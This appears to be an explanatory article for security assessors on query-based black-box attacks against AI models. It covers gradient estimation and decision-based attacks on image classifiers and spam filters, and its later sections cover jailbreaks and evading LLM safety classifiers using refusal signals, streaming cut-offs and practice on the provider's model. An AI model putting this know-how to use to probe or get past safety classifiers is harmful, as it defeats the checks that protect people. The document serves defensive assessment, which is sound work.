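# Query-based black-box attacks on AI models: access settings, attack strategies and the limits that stop them

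## What a query-based attack is

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends an AI model many inputs and uses the replies to work out how to make it fail. The attacker needs no copy of the model and never sees its weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers have attacked spam filters, image classifiers and chat systems this way. The attack needs only the access that every customer has, so it concerns anyone who puts a model online.

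Most of the theory developed around classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image filter on a social media site might have two classes, "acceptable" and "banned". The classifier computes a score for each class, usually a probability, and chooses the class with the highest score. Pictures that score 0.93 and 0.51 for "banned" are both banned, although the second is far closer to being accepted. An attacker can see this difference only if the classifier returns its scores as well as its decision. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, therefore separates score-based attacks from decision-based ones.

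A loss function measures the error in a model's output as one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the model gives a banned picture a probability of 0.93 of being banned, the loss is about 0.07, and if it gives 0.51, the loss is about 0.67. An attacker tries to raise the loss, which training is designed to lower. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. For an image, it shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter.

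An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model handles it wrongly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, writes the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change, and requires the size of δ to stay below a limit ε, called the perturbation bound. Without this limit, an attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter could replace it with a harmless one, which would pass but would not get the banned picture through.

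Two distances are common. If a grey image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and an altered version has 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 4. If all three original pixels are instead brightened by 4, the ℓ∞ distance is still 4, but the ℓ2 distance is √48, or about 6.9. An ℓ∞ bound therefore allows a faint change across the whole picture, while under an ℓ2 bound every changed pixel adds to the total distance.

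Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the class the attacker chose. The two are the same for a filter with two classes, because there is only one wrong class it can give.

### With the weights and without them

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights, computes the gradient directly and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Few outsiders have this access. According to NIST, the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

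In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target's weights and so uses a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls. The attacker creates an adversarial example on the surrogate by white-box methods and then tries it on the target. This can work without any earlier contact with the target, which suits a malware author who cannot test files against the victim's detector. It works well only if the two models have similar boundaries between classes, and the attacker may have no way of knowing whether they do.

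In a query-based attack, the attacker sends a candidate input to the target model, reads the reply, adjusts the input and sends it again. Many attacks combine this with a transfer attack, for instance by using a surrogate model to find a good starting point and then refining it with queries to the target. Most authors call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box", as do the sections that follow. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) instead classifies query-based attacks as "gray-box", because a model's replies reveal some information about it, and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks.

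A query-based attack can work without access to the model's weights because the attacker only needs to know how the model behaves near one particular input, which queries can reveal. Suppose an image filter returns its scores. The attacker sends a picture, sends it again with one pixel value slightly increased, and divides the change in the loss by the change in that value. The result approximates one entry of the gradient, and repeating this for every pixel value approximates the whole gradient. This takes many queries, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and much of the research since has tried to find a useful direction with far fewer. If the model returns only decisions, attackers look for the boundary where the decision flips. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) defines query-based attacks by these two activities,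 estimating gradients and estimating decision boundaries from outputs alone.

### One attack on an image filter

Suppose a filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked". An attacker wants a version of a banned picture that looks the same but gets through. The figures in this example are invented, but the procedure is a simplified form of a real family of attacks.

The attacker starts with a harmless landscape that the filter allows and that lies at an ℓ2 distance of 64 from the banned picture. Starting with small alterations to the banned picture would produce only "blocked" replies, and the attacker couldn't tell from these which alteration came closest to passing. A half-and-half blend of the two pictures, at distance 32, is allowed, but a blend that is three-quarters banned picture, at distance 16, is blocked. The attacker then tries distance 24, which is allowed, and distance 20, which is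 blocked. After four blends, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between distances 20 and 24.

The image at distance 24 still looks like a double exposure. The attacker now tries small random changes, each of which also moves the image slightly closer to the banned picture. If the filter allows the changed image, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it and tries another. This works because the boundary is much closer to the banned picture in some directions than in others, and the accepted changes lead the attacker along the boundary towards a point where it is closer. Suppose that after 600 queries the distance is down to 5, within a perturbation bound of 6. The image now looks like the banned picture, and the filter still allows it.

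Each exchange in this story is a query, meaning one input and the reply it produces. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker can or will make for one goal. With a budget of 500, this attack would have failed. The attack success rate is the share of goals achieved within a stated budget and bound. If the attacker tries 100 banned pictures and 80 get through within those limits, the rate is 80%.

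Published success rates often leave out part of this definition, which makes them hard for an assessor to interpret. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) checked whether the success rates reported for 20 attacks required three conditions: the model gives the wrong class, the attack stays within a fixed number of queries, and the altered image stays within a fixed distance of the original. Only two of the 20 attacks had a reported rate that required all three. One attack's reported 100% looked stronger than another's 92.2%, but the first attack had no distance limit.

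The total number of queries is also an incomplete measure of cost. A flagged query is one that the target system classifies as bad, such as every "blocked" in the example. What counts is the filter's verdict and not the truth. A puppy that the filter blocks by mistake is a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example is not, however offensive the picture. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that flagged queries cost much more than others, because they can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban, and they write the attacker's bill as

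cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

If each of the 600 queries costs a tenth of a cent, and 350 of them are blocked at a cost of one dollar each in replacement accounts, the attacker pays 60 cents for the queries and 350 dollars for the accounts.

Their measurements suggest that this is a serious problem for the attacker. They ran five attacks on a standard image classifier, using only its decisions, and counted a query as flagged when the classifier assigned it to the class the attacker was trying to evade. The attack that needed the fewest queries took a median of 328 to get within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale, and 244 of those were flagged. The one that needed the most took 9,731 to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10, with 4,975 flagged. For all five attacks, at least half of the queries would have counted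 against the attacker's account.

Real attackers may not bother with query-based attacks. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of an optimisation procedure. If such simple edits can fool a system, they are a more urgent problem for it than query-based attacks.

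### Where the idea came from

Cryptographers had met the same problem earlier. They call a system an "oracle" if its responses leak the answer to a fixed question about a secret, and an oracle attack recovers the secret by querying the system repeatedly. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed how to read an RSA-encrypted message by sending queries to a server that held the key. The server returned an error whenever a decrypted message had the wrong format, and the right format began with two fixed bytes. RSA allows anyone to multiply a hidden message by a number of their choice without decrypting it. If the server accepted the product, the attacker knew that it began with those two bytes, which ruled out most of the values the original message could have had. The attacker chose each new multiplier based on earlier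 replies, and towards the end each acceptance cut the remaining range roughly in half.

Each reply carried one bit, yes or no. Bleichenbacher expected the attack to need about 2²⁰ messages, roughly a million, for a typical key of the time, so it became known as the million message attack. Fifteen years later, Bardou, Focardi and colleagues (2013) cut that number about seventyfold in *The “Million Message Attack” in 15,000 Messages*. Anyone who had judged a system safe because a million messages seemed too many would have had to reconsider. Every query count for attacks on AI models calls for the same caution, because a later attack may need fewer queries.

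*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) brought the question to machine learning. Earlier work on evading spam filters had assumed a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek's spammer instead has a test account behind the filter, sends messages to it and watches which ones arrive. The filter is linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The spammer wants a version of the spam that passes with as few changed words as possible, and does not try to reconstruct the filter.

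Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and undoes its differences from the spam one at a time, keeping each step after which the message still passes. Then it tries to replace two remaining changes with a single different one, and it stops when neither step shortens the list of changes. They proved that the result never needs more than twice the smallest possible number of changes. For filters with continuous inputs, they proved the stronger result that yes-or-no replies are enough to recover the weights, up to a common scale, as precisely as the attacker likes. The attacker places an input just below the threshold and raises one feature until the verdict flips. If one feature has to rise by 1 and another by 4, the second has a quarter of the first's weight.

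In tests on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the optimum. The median successful run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer tried. The algorithm failed in 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other because it never found a single word that changed the filter's classification. A spammer who sent a quarter of a million test emails would be noticed, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to make proofs easier and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer.

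### From filters to language models

A large language model returns text instead of a class, and its developers train it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model give an answer it was supposed to refuse. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that jailbreaks still work despite safety training. The distinction between scores and decisions also applies to language models, since some interfaces return the probabilities of the words the model produces and others return only the words.

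Many providers add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The attacker then faces something like the image filter again. In the setting that *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes, the attacker can submit any text and see the final outcome, but not the classifier's inner workings. To succeed there, a prompt has to get past the defence and still carry enough of the harmful request to draw a harmful answer. The perturbation bound no longer applies, since the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, and a person or a program has to judge whether the answer is the one the attacker wanted. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, describes black-box optimisation of jailbreaks as a feedback-driven search through possible prompts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports automated jailbreaks of the strongest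 safety classifiers in commercial use with only one bit of feedback per query, flagged or not flagged.

A person assessing a system of either kind needs to know what the attacker sees, how few queries suffice, and what limits would make the attack impractical. The answers depend on one another. NIST says recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but a figure like that holds only for a given kind of reply and a given perturbation bound. Suya and colleagues point out that the provider's rate limits, the price of queries or the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion can limit the number of queries. Sometimes there is no limit, for example when the attacker has the model on their own hardware inside a sealed enclave.

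Researchers disagree about how much flagged queries deter attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to cut the number of flags, in some cases to a few hundred. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) responds that a few hundred flags are still plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) finds that such stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is expensive even when each query is cheap.

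## Describing what an attacker can send and see

An attack's query count applies only to a given kind of access, so anyone assessing a system should write down what outsiders can send to it and what they get back before looking up which attacks apply.

### Four dimensions of access

In their survey, Suya and colleagues describe an attacker's position along four dimensions. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. An attacker who can't make these earlier queries is limited to transfer attacks.

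The second dimension is how detailed the reply is. Given a photograph of skiers, a label-only classifier returns only "skiing". A top-k classifier returns the k highest-ranked classes with their scores, such as "skiing 0.71, snow 0.12, mountain 0.05" when k is 3. It includes the score even when k is 1. Other classifiers return a score for every class.

Researchers disagree about which kind of reply is usual. Suya and colleagues think that most commercial services return a few top scores. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, uses tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the top label. An assessor can find out what a given system returns by sending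 it a test request.

The third dimension is how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and the fourth is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful surrogate model. An attacker's data may be good on one dimension and poor on the other. Someone attacking a face recognition system may have a few pictures taken with the same camera and in the same setting as the training photographs, but far too few to train a surrogate. An attacker targeting a medical image classifier can download ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but everyday photographs look little like medical scans.

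Many attackers need no data at all, because other people have already published suitable surrogates. Suya and colleagues rate these pretrained models by how similar their training data is to the target's. They also tested surrogates with Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack alone needed 2,317 queries on average. The average fell to 117 when they first sent the target adversarial examples created on four surrogate models and used Square Attack only for the images on which those failed. Both versions succeeded every time. An assessor who ignores surrogates could therefore overestimate the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of about twenty. Outside image classification, and especially in security work, suitable published models may not exist.

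The four dimensions give 24 combinations in the survey's table, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Those 12 include every setting where the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although the researchers consider such data the easiest kind to get in practice. The lack of a published attack designed for a setting is poor evidence that a system in it is safe. Attackers can ignore information they don't need, so a service that returns its top five scores is also exposed to every label-only attack.

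### How much a detailed reply is worth

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) contains the first measured comparison of the three kinds of reply. Each attack had to make a standard ImageNet classifier return a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

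| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The researchers recorded how many queries each attack used, up to a cap set high rather than at a realistic limit. In the first setting, the cap was a million queries. They ran the label-only attack on 100 images and the others on 1,000, so the label-only success rate is the least certain of the three.

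Most of the jump from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million comes from having to estimate the missing score. For each estimate, the attack added random noise to the image 50 times and checked how often the target class still ranked first. Multiplying 49,624 by 50 gives about 2.5 million queries. The 2.7 million figure therefore reflects this particular way of replacing the score, and later researchers found ways that need fewer queries.

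In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) limited a label-only attack to 5,000 queries per image. It succeeded in 40% of targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, and the successful ones took a median of about 645 queries. They allowed changes of up to 0.2, four times the bound that Ilyas and colleagues used, and attacked a different classifier, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, it is unwise to assume that a label-only attack still takes millions of queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also designed their label-only attack to work with few queries, and they tested it on commercial services.

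In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker's own data. The 40% came from an attacker with a single picture of the class they wanted the model to return. With 30 such pictures, the rate rose to 77%. Under the survey's categories, both attackers would have insufficient data, because 30 pictures are far too few to train a surrogate, so a careful description should give the actual number of pictures.

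Attackers who see all scores still do much better than those who see only the label. Suya and colleagues found that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, in a setting where attacks that use all scores almost always succeed. They also tested attacks that receive only the top class and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. They had found only one published attack designed for top-k replies, by Ilyas and colleagues, so they adapted Square Attack to the same task. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one but did worse than SignFlip in most cases, even though SignFlip uses only the label.

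More feedback cannot hurt an attacker who makes the best use of it. Let V(label) be the highest success rate that any attack could reach in a given number of queries when it sees only labels, and define V(top-1) and V(all) in the same way for the other two kinds of reply. An attacker who receives the top score can discard it and run the best label-only attack, so

V(label) ≤ V(top-1) ≤ V(all).

SignFlip outperformed the other attack only because that attack was far from the best possible one. Top-k replies are awkward for targeted attacks because the target class is usually outside the top k at the start, so the attacker can't see its score. The attack has to start from an image of the target class and move towards the original image while keeping the target class in the top k. Untargeted attacks avoid this problem because they need to lower the score of the correct class, which stays on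 top until the attack succeeds. Few people have worked on targeted attacks with top-k replies, so the published query counts for them will probably fall.

### Indirect feedback and unlimited queries

Some systems, such as a victim's malware detector or a network intrusion monitor, have no query interface. An attacker may still learn something indirectly, for example from whether the malware keeps sending data back or whether an account stays open. These signals can take days to appear and can have causes other than the system's decision, and a failed attempt may alert the defender. A description of such a system should therefore record how long the signals take and how reliably the attacker can interpret them.

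Published attacks sometimes assume more access than a real attacker would have. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examines an attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is assumed to be a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's internals and at least part of the access log. But hospital IT staff would normally run such a model, and a nurse who asked to query it would look suspicious. Thirty percent of a week's log is about 24,700 access requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140.

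Other systems reveal more than their owners intended. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* also describes a spam filter from Proofpoint, an email security company, that nominally gave only a yes-or-no outcome but wrote its model's scores into the headers of scanned emails. Researchers who noticed this sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a surrogate on them. In another case, researchers at Kaspersky attacked their company's own malware detector, for which the user's computer extracts a file's features and uploads only those. The detector's yes-or-no answers were enough to train a surrogate that produced working evasions.

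At the other extreme, the attacker has the model on their own hardware. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn photographs of real people into moving faces. They fed the result to a facial recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera, and used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, the facial recognition app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts.

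When queries are free, attackers try to save computing time instead, and this can change which attack is best. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks. One, which chooses each query using a statistical model of all earlier replies, succeeded more often at low query counts. The other, RayS, does little calculation between queries and succeeded far more often in the same computing time. For a model that runs on customers' devices, an assessor should rank attacks by computing time.

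### Additions for language models

The same description works for a language model, but it needs more detail about both what the attacker sends and what they see. A person typing into a chat window controls only their own messages. A developer using the programming interface can usually also write the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and supply the earlier conversation, including answers the model supposedly gave.

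If the interface returns only text, the attacker has to judge from that text whether an attempt came close. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, where a token is a word or part of a word. These are also called logprobs because they come as logarithms. Interfaces usually list them for only the few most likely tokens at each position, which is called top-k form.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. An attacker who can read it may learn why the model refused, which the refusal alone doesn't reveal. A description of the attacker's access should specify whether they see the full reasoning, a summary or none of it, and what they see when a request fails. A refusal by the model and a block by a separate safety classifier call for different changes to the prompt, so telling them apart helps the attacker.

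An attacker can trust a single reply more if they can control how the model samples its output. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the attacker can set it to zero, a changed answer most likely comes from a change in the prompt. If they can't, the same prompt may fail once and work the next time, so they have to repeat queries to see whether a change helped.

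Fine-tuning access lets a customer change the provider's model by training it further on their own examples. The survey by Suya and colleagues does not cover attackers who can influence training, although they consider such attackers potentially very powerful. Query counts for a fixed model do not apply to these attackers, so an assessor should treat fine-tuning access as a separate case.

### What leading interfaces return in late 2026

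OpenAI has withdrawn several kinds of feedback from its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return token probabilities or let the caller set the temperature or top_p, a setting that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. While the model works as an agent, separate monitoring can stop a conversation for review. An attacker might notice the stop, but it can come some time after the message that caused it.

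The rules vary by model, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user received token probabilities from GPT-5.1, but other models in the GPT-5 series rejected the same kind of request. Another user found that GPT-5.1 returned them only when the request included a particular extra option. An assessor who tried only one model, or one form of the request, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether token probabilities were available.

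OpenAI's reasoning models may not show their reasoning either. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer posted a complete reply from GPT-5.2 in which the reasoning was encrypted and the field for a readable summary was empty.

A description of an attacker's access should state how many answers one request can produce. OpenAI's Decisions interface, generally available since October 2026, accepts up to 400 questions per request and returns answers in a preset format, so a customer limited to 1,000 requests could receive 400,000 answers.

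Anthropic returns more information about blocked requests. Its recent models have safety classifiers, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the caller sees when one of them intervenes. The reply is marked as a refusal and normally names a policy area: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a general category for other harms. It also includes a short written explanation, whose wording can change. If the refusal fits no named category, the policy area and explanation fields are both empty.

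An attacker who receives the answer piece by piece can also see roughly how far it got before the block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the classifiers can act while the model is still sending its answer. The boundary-point attacks on safety classifiers described in the previous section required only knowing whether a classifier had flagged a query. Here the attacker usually also learns the policy area, and sometimes which part of the answer came just before the block. Refusals by the model itself carry the same mark as classifier blocks, but the caller can tell from the policy area which classifier acted, as Anthropic notes in a guide to Claude Fable 5.

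Callers can ask Anthropic to pass a blocked request to another model automatically. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that use this option usually go straight to the substitute. An attacker who leaves the option on may therefore be testing the wrong model, but the reply names the model that answered, so the attacker can notice and switch the option off. Anthropic also lets callers read a summary of the model's reasoning, but a classifier blocks requests to copy the reasoning itself into the answer.

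What an attacker can see also depends on the interface used to reach the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, the user Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply said that this interface did not support them yet. The exchange does not show what Google's own interface returned.

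### Three deployments described

The three deployments below are invented but combine features of real systems. The chat assistant follows the interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in late 2026. An assessor would replace each entry with results from testing the actual system.

| | Image moderation filter | Chat assistant with a safety classifier | Model inside another company's product |
|---|---|---|---|
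| What the attacker sends | Image files, which the site compresses | Text and images, system prompt, earlier conversation | Short messages, to which the company adds hidden instructions |
| Interactive queries | Yes, through any user account | Yes, through a developer account | Yes, through the product's chat window |
| Detail of the reply | "Posted" or "removed" | Answer text, no token probabilities | Answer text, possibly edited by the company |
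| Signals when a request fails | None beyond the decision | Refusal mark, policy area, point at which the answer stopped | A standard apology, whatever the cause |
| Visible reasoning | None | Summary | None |
| Sampling control | Does not apply | None | None |
| Attacker's own data | Many photographs, few that match the training data | Public collections of harmful requests | A few conversations with the product |
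| Pretrained surrogates | Published image classifiers | Models with downloadable weights | The same model, bought directly from its provider |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Not through the product |

The filter is label-only, so attacks that need scores do not apply to it directly, though a published classifier can still supply a good starting point. The assessor should also check how quickly the decision arrives. If the site posts every picture immediately and removes banned ones hours later, each query takes hours, and an attack that needs 600 queries one after another could take months.

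The chat assistant doesn't return token probabilities, but its signals about blocked requests partly make up for this. From them, an attacker can learn whether the classifier acted and roughly which topic triggered it. The attacker also controls the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and so can vary far more than a person using a chat window.

The third deployment looks the hardest to attack because the attacker can't tell whether a failed request was refused by the model, blocked by the provider's classifier or blocked by the company's own software. They may not even know which model they are using. If they can find out or guess, however, they can open an account with the provider and practise on the same model, where they get the fuller replies described in the second column. They then only have to send the product the finished prompt and perhaps a few corrected versions to allow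 for the hidden instructions.

The provider may also have trouble telling this attacker apart from the company's other customers, since all their requests arrive through the company's account. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI points companies that build on the model to "safety identifiers", labels they attach to requests to show which end user sent each one. The assessor should find out whether the company sends them, because without them, every user of the product loses access if the provider suspends the account behind an attack.

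## How attacks use returned scores

When a model returns scores, an attacker can tell whether a change to the input helped, even if the decision stays the same. Score-based attacks use this in two ways. In gradient estimation, the attacker queries a batch of inputs close to the current one, estimates which direction raises the loss, and moves the input that way. In random search, the attacker tries a change and keeps it if the scores improve. Researchers developed the main attacks of both kinds on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020. Query counts from those years show how quickly the number of queries needed fell, but they are dated, and an attacker today may need fewer queries, or more against a newer model.

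### Estimating the gradient

Let F(x) be the number that the attacker wants to raise, such as the loss or the probability of a target class. The simplest method is the one-pixel-at-a-time estimate from the first section, known as finite differences. If s is the small step and d is a list with a 1 for the chosen pixel value and a 0 for every other, the slope is roughly

[F(x + s·d) − F(x)] / s.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry note in *Prior Convictions* (2018) that a smaller step gives a more accurate estimate of the slope but is more vulnerable to noise and limited precision. For example, if a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, a step that changes the score by 0.001 will usually seem to have no effect.

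*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a two-sided version, which compares F(x + s·d) with F(x − s·d). One of its targets was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. That is about three hours at 20 milliseconds per query, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients.

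ZOO therefore estimates the slopes for a small batch of pixel values at a time, rather than the full gradient, and changes those values before moving on to another batch. It also searches for a smaller, coarser change and enlarges it to the size of the image, and it more often samples the pixels that seem to matter most. Chen and colleagues found it about as effective as a leading white-box attack. According to *Prior Convictions*, it still needed hundreds of thousands of queries for an ImageNet classifier.

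The next big saving came from changing all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, adapted a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws n random directions, each of which changes every pixel value by a random amount, and computes

estimate = sum over the n directions of [F(x + s·d) − F(x − s·d)]·d, divided by 2ns.

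The bracket measures how much F rises along the direction d, so directions that raise F a lot get a large weight and directions that lower it get a negative one. The estimator is called antithetic because it pairs each direction with its opposite.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and F = 3a + b. The true gradient is (3, 1), but the attacker doesn't know this. Starting from (1, 1) with s = 0.1, the attacker draws the directions (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) and sends four queries:

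| Direction | Forward query | Backward query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | F(1.1, 1.05) = 4.35 | F(0.9, 0.95) = 3.65 | 0.7 |
| (−0.5, 1) | F(0.95, 1.1) = 3.95 | F(1.05, 0.9) = 4.05 | −0.1 |

The sum is 0.7 × (1, 0.5) − 0.1 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). Dividing by 2ns, which is 0.4, gives (1.875, 0.625). This estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient, because the components of both are in a ratio of 3 to 1. The match is exact because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, and there are as many of them as there are pixel values. The first pair of queries alone would have given (3.5, 1.75), which is about 8 degrees off, but a step in that direction would still have raised F.

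Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker uses only the signs of the estimate's entries, so its wrong length doesn't matter. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed step, up if its entry in the estimate is positive and down if it is negative. The attacker then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge, which is called projection. Ilyas and colleagues used a step of 0.01 and a bound of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel value that started at 0.40 could therefore move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, and after five steps in one direction, a sixth would have no effect.

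An attacker can test far fewer directions than a real image has pixel values. In the same experiments, each gradient estimate used 50 queries to test 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With 25 random directions, the similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so a single estimate is almost useless. The attack still works because the true gradient changes slowly, while the errors differ from one estimate to the next and largely cancel. The median attack took 231 steps, using the 11,550 queries reported in the previous section.

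An attack can also succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry took the true gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs at random. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so only about 60% of all the signs were correct. Moving every pixel value once by 0.05 according to its sign still made the classifier misclassify more than 60% of the images.

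The number of pixel values affects the number of queries much less for NES than for finite differences. In the 2017 experiments, targeted attacks with a bound of 0.05 and a cap of a million queries took an average of 24,780 queries on Inception v3 and 4,910 on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The larger images have 87 times as many values but needed only five times as many queries. This comparison is rough because the two classifiers also differed in other ways. One likely reason for the small gap is that the same ℓ∞ bound allows a larger total change in a larger image. If every value changes by 0.05, the ℓ2 distance is about 2.8 for the small image and 26 for the large one.

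F doesn't have to be a probability. Google's Cloud Vision service returned "confidence scores" that did not add up to one. To stop it from recognising a rifle, Ilyas and colleagues lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels. An assessor should therefore treat any number that rises and falls with the model's confidence as a score.

### Using prior knowledge of the gradient

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible method when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Doing better requires some advance knowledge, called a prior, and they found two useful priors.

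Attackers can estimate gradients with fewer queries by using two priors, which are assumptions about what the gradient looks like. The first is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. *Prior Convictions* measured the true gradients during NES attacks on 1,000 images and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive steps. NES does not use this similarity and estimates each gradient from scratch. The second prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, just as they tend to have similar colours. An attacker can estimate one slope per colour channel for a whole square tile instead of for each pixel. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, an image for Inception v3 has about 7,500 slopes to estimate instead of 268,203.

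Their attack treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the chosen one. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient and uses queries to test slightly altered versions of it. The attacker then shifts the estimate towards the version that did better and carries it over to the next step. The results below are for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 under an ℓ∞ bound, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

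| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, only images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous gradient only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, previous gradient and tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 703 |

The second attack's average query count in the middle column is slightly higher than that of NES because it includes harder images, on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the second attack needed 30% fewer queries. Under an ℓ2 bound, the full bandit attack raised the success rate from 65.6% to 84.5%.

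Tiling is a simple way to confine the search to a subspace, a smaller set of directions within the space of all possible changes. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why much smaller subspaces should exist. A classifier with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 scores, and the gradient of any loss based on them is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual scores. The loss gradient therefore lies in a subspace with at most 1,000 dimensions, however many pixels the image has. However, the attacker doesn't know the gradients of the individual scores, and they change with the image.

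They solved this by learning a subspace from a different model. They computed gradients for 9,000 images on a publicly available classifier and picked out the parts that mattered most to its decisions. They then used these parts to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. During the attack, they drew random short codes and used the autoencoder to expand each one into a full-size direction. This makes the method partly a surrogate attack, although the other model can differ from the target in design and training data.

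Adding this to the bandit attack from 2018 greatly reduced the smallest ℓ2 distance at which it succeeded. When the attack ran until it had nearly stopped improving, the median distance over 100 images fell from 11.18 to 2.73 on a classifier for bird species and from 10.55 to 4.00 on an ImageNet classifier. A strict bound still stopped most attempts. With the ℓ2 distance limited to 2, the ImageNet classifier was still right on 84% of the images, compared with 98% under the original attack.

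### Random search

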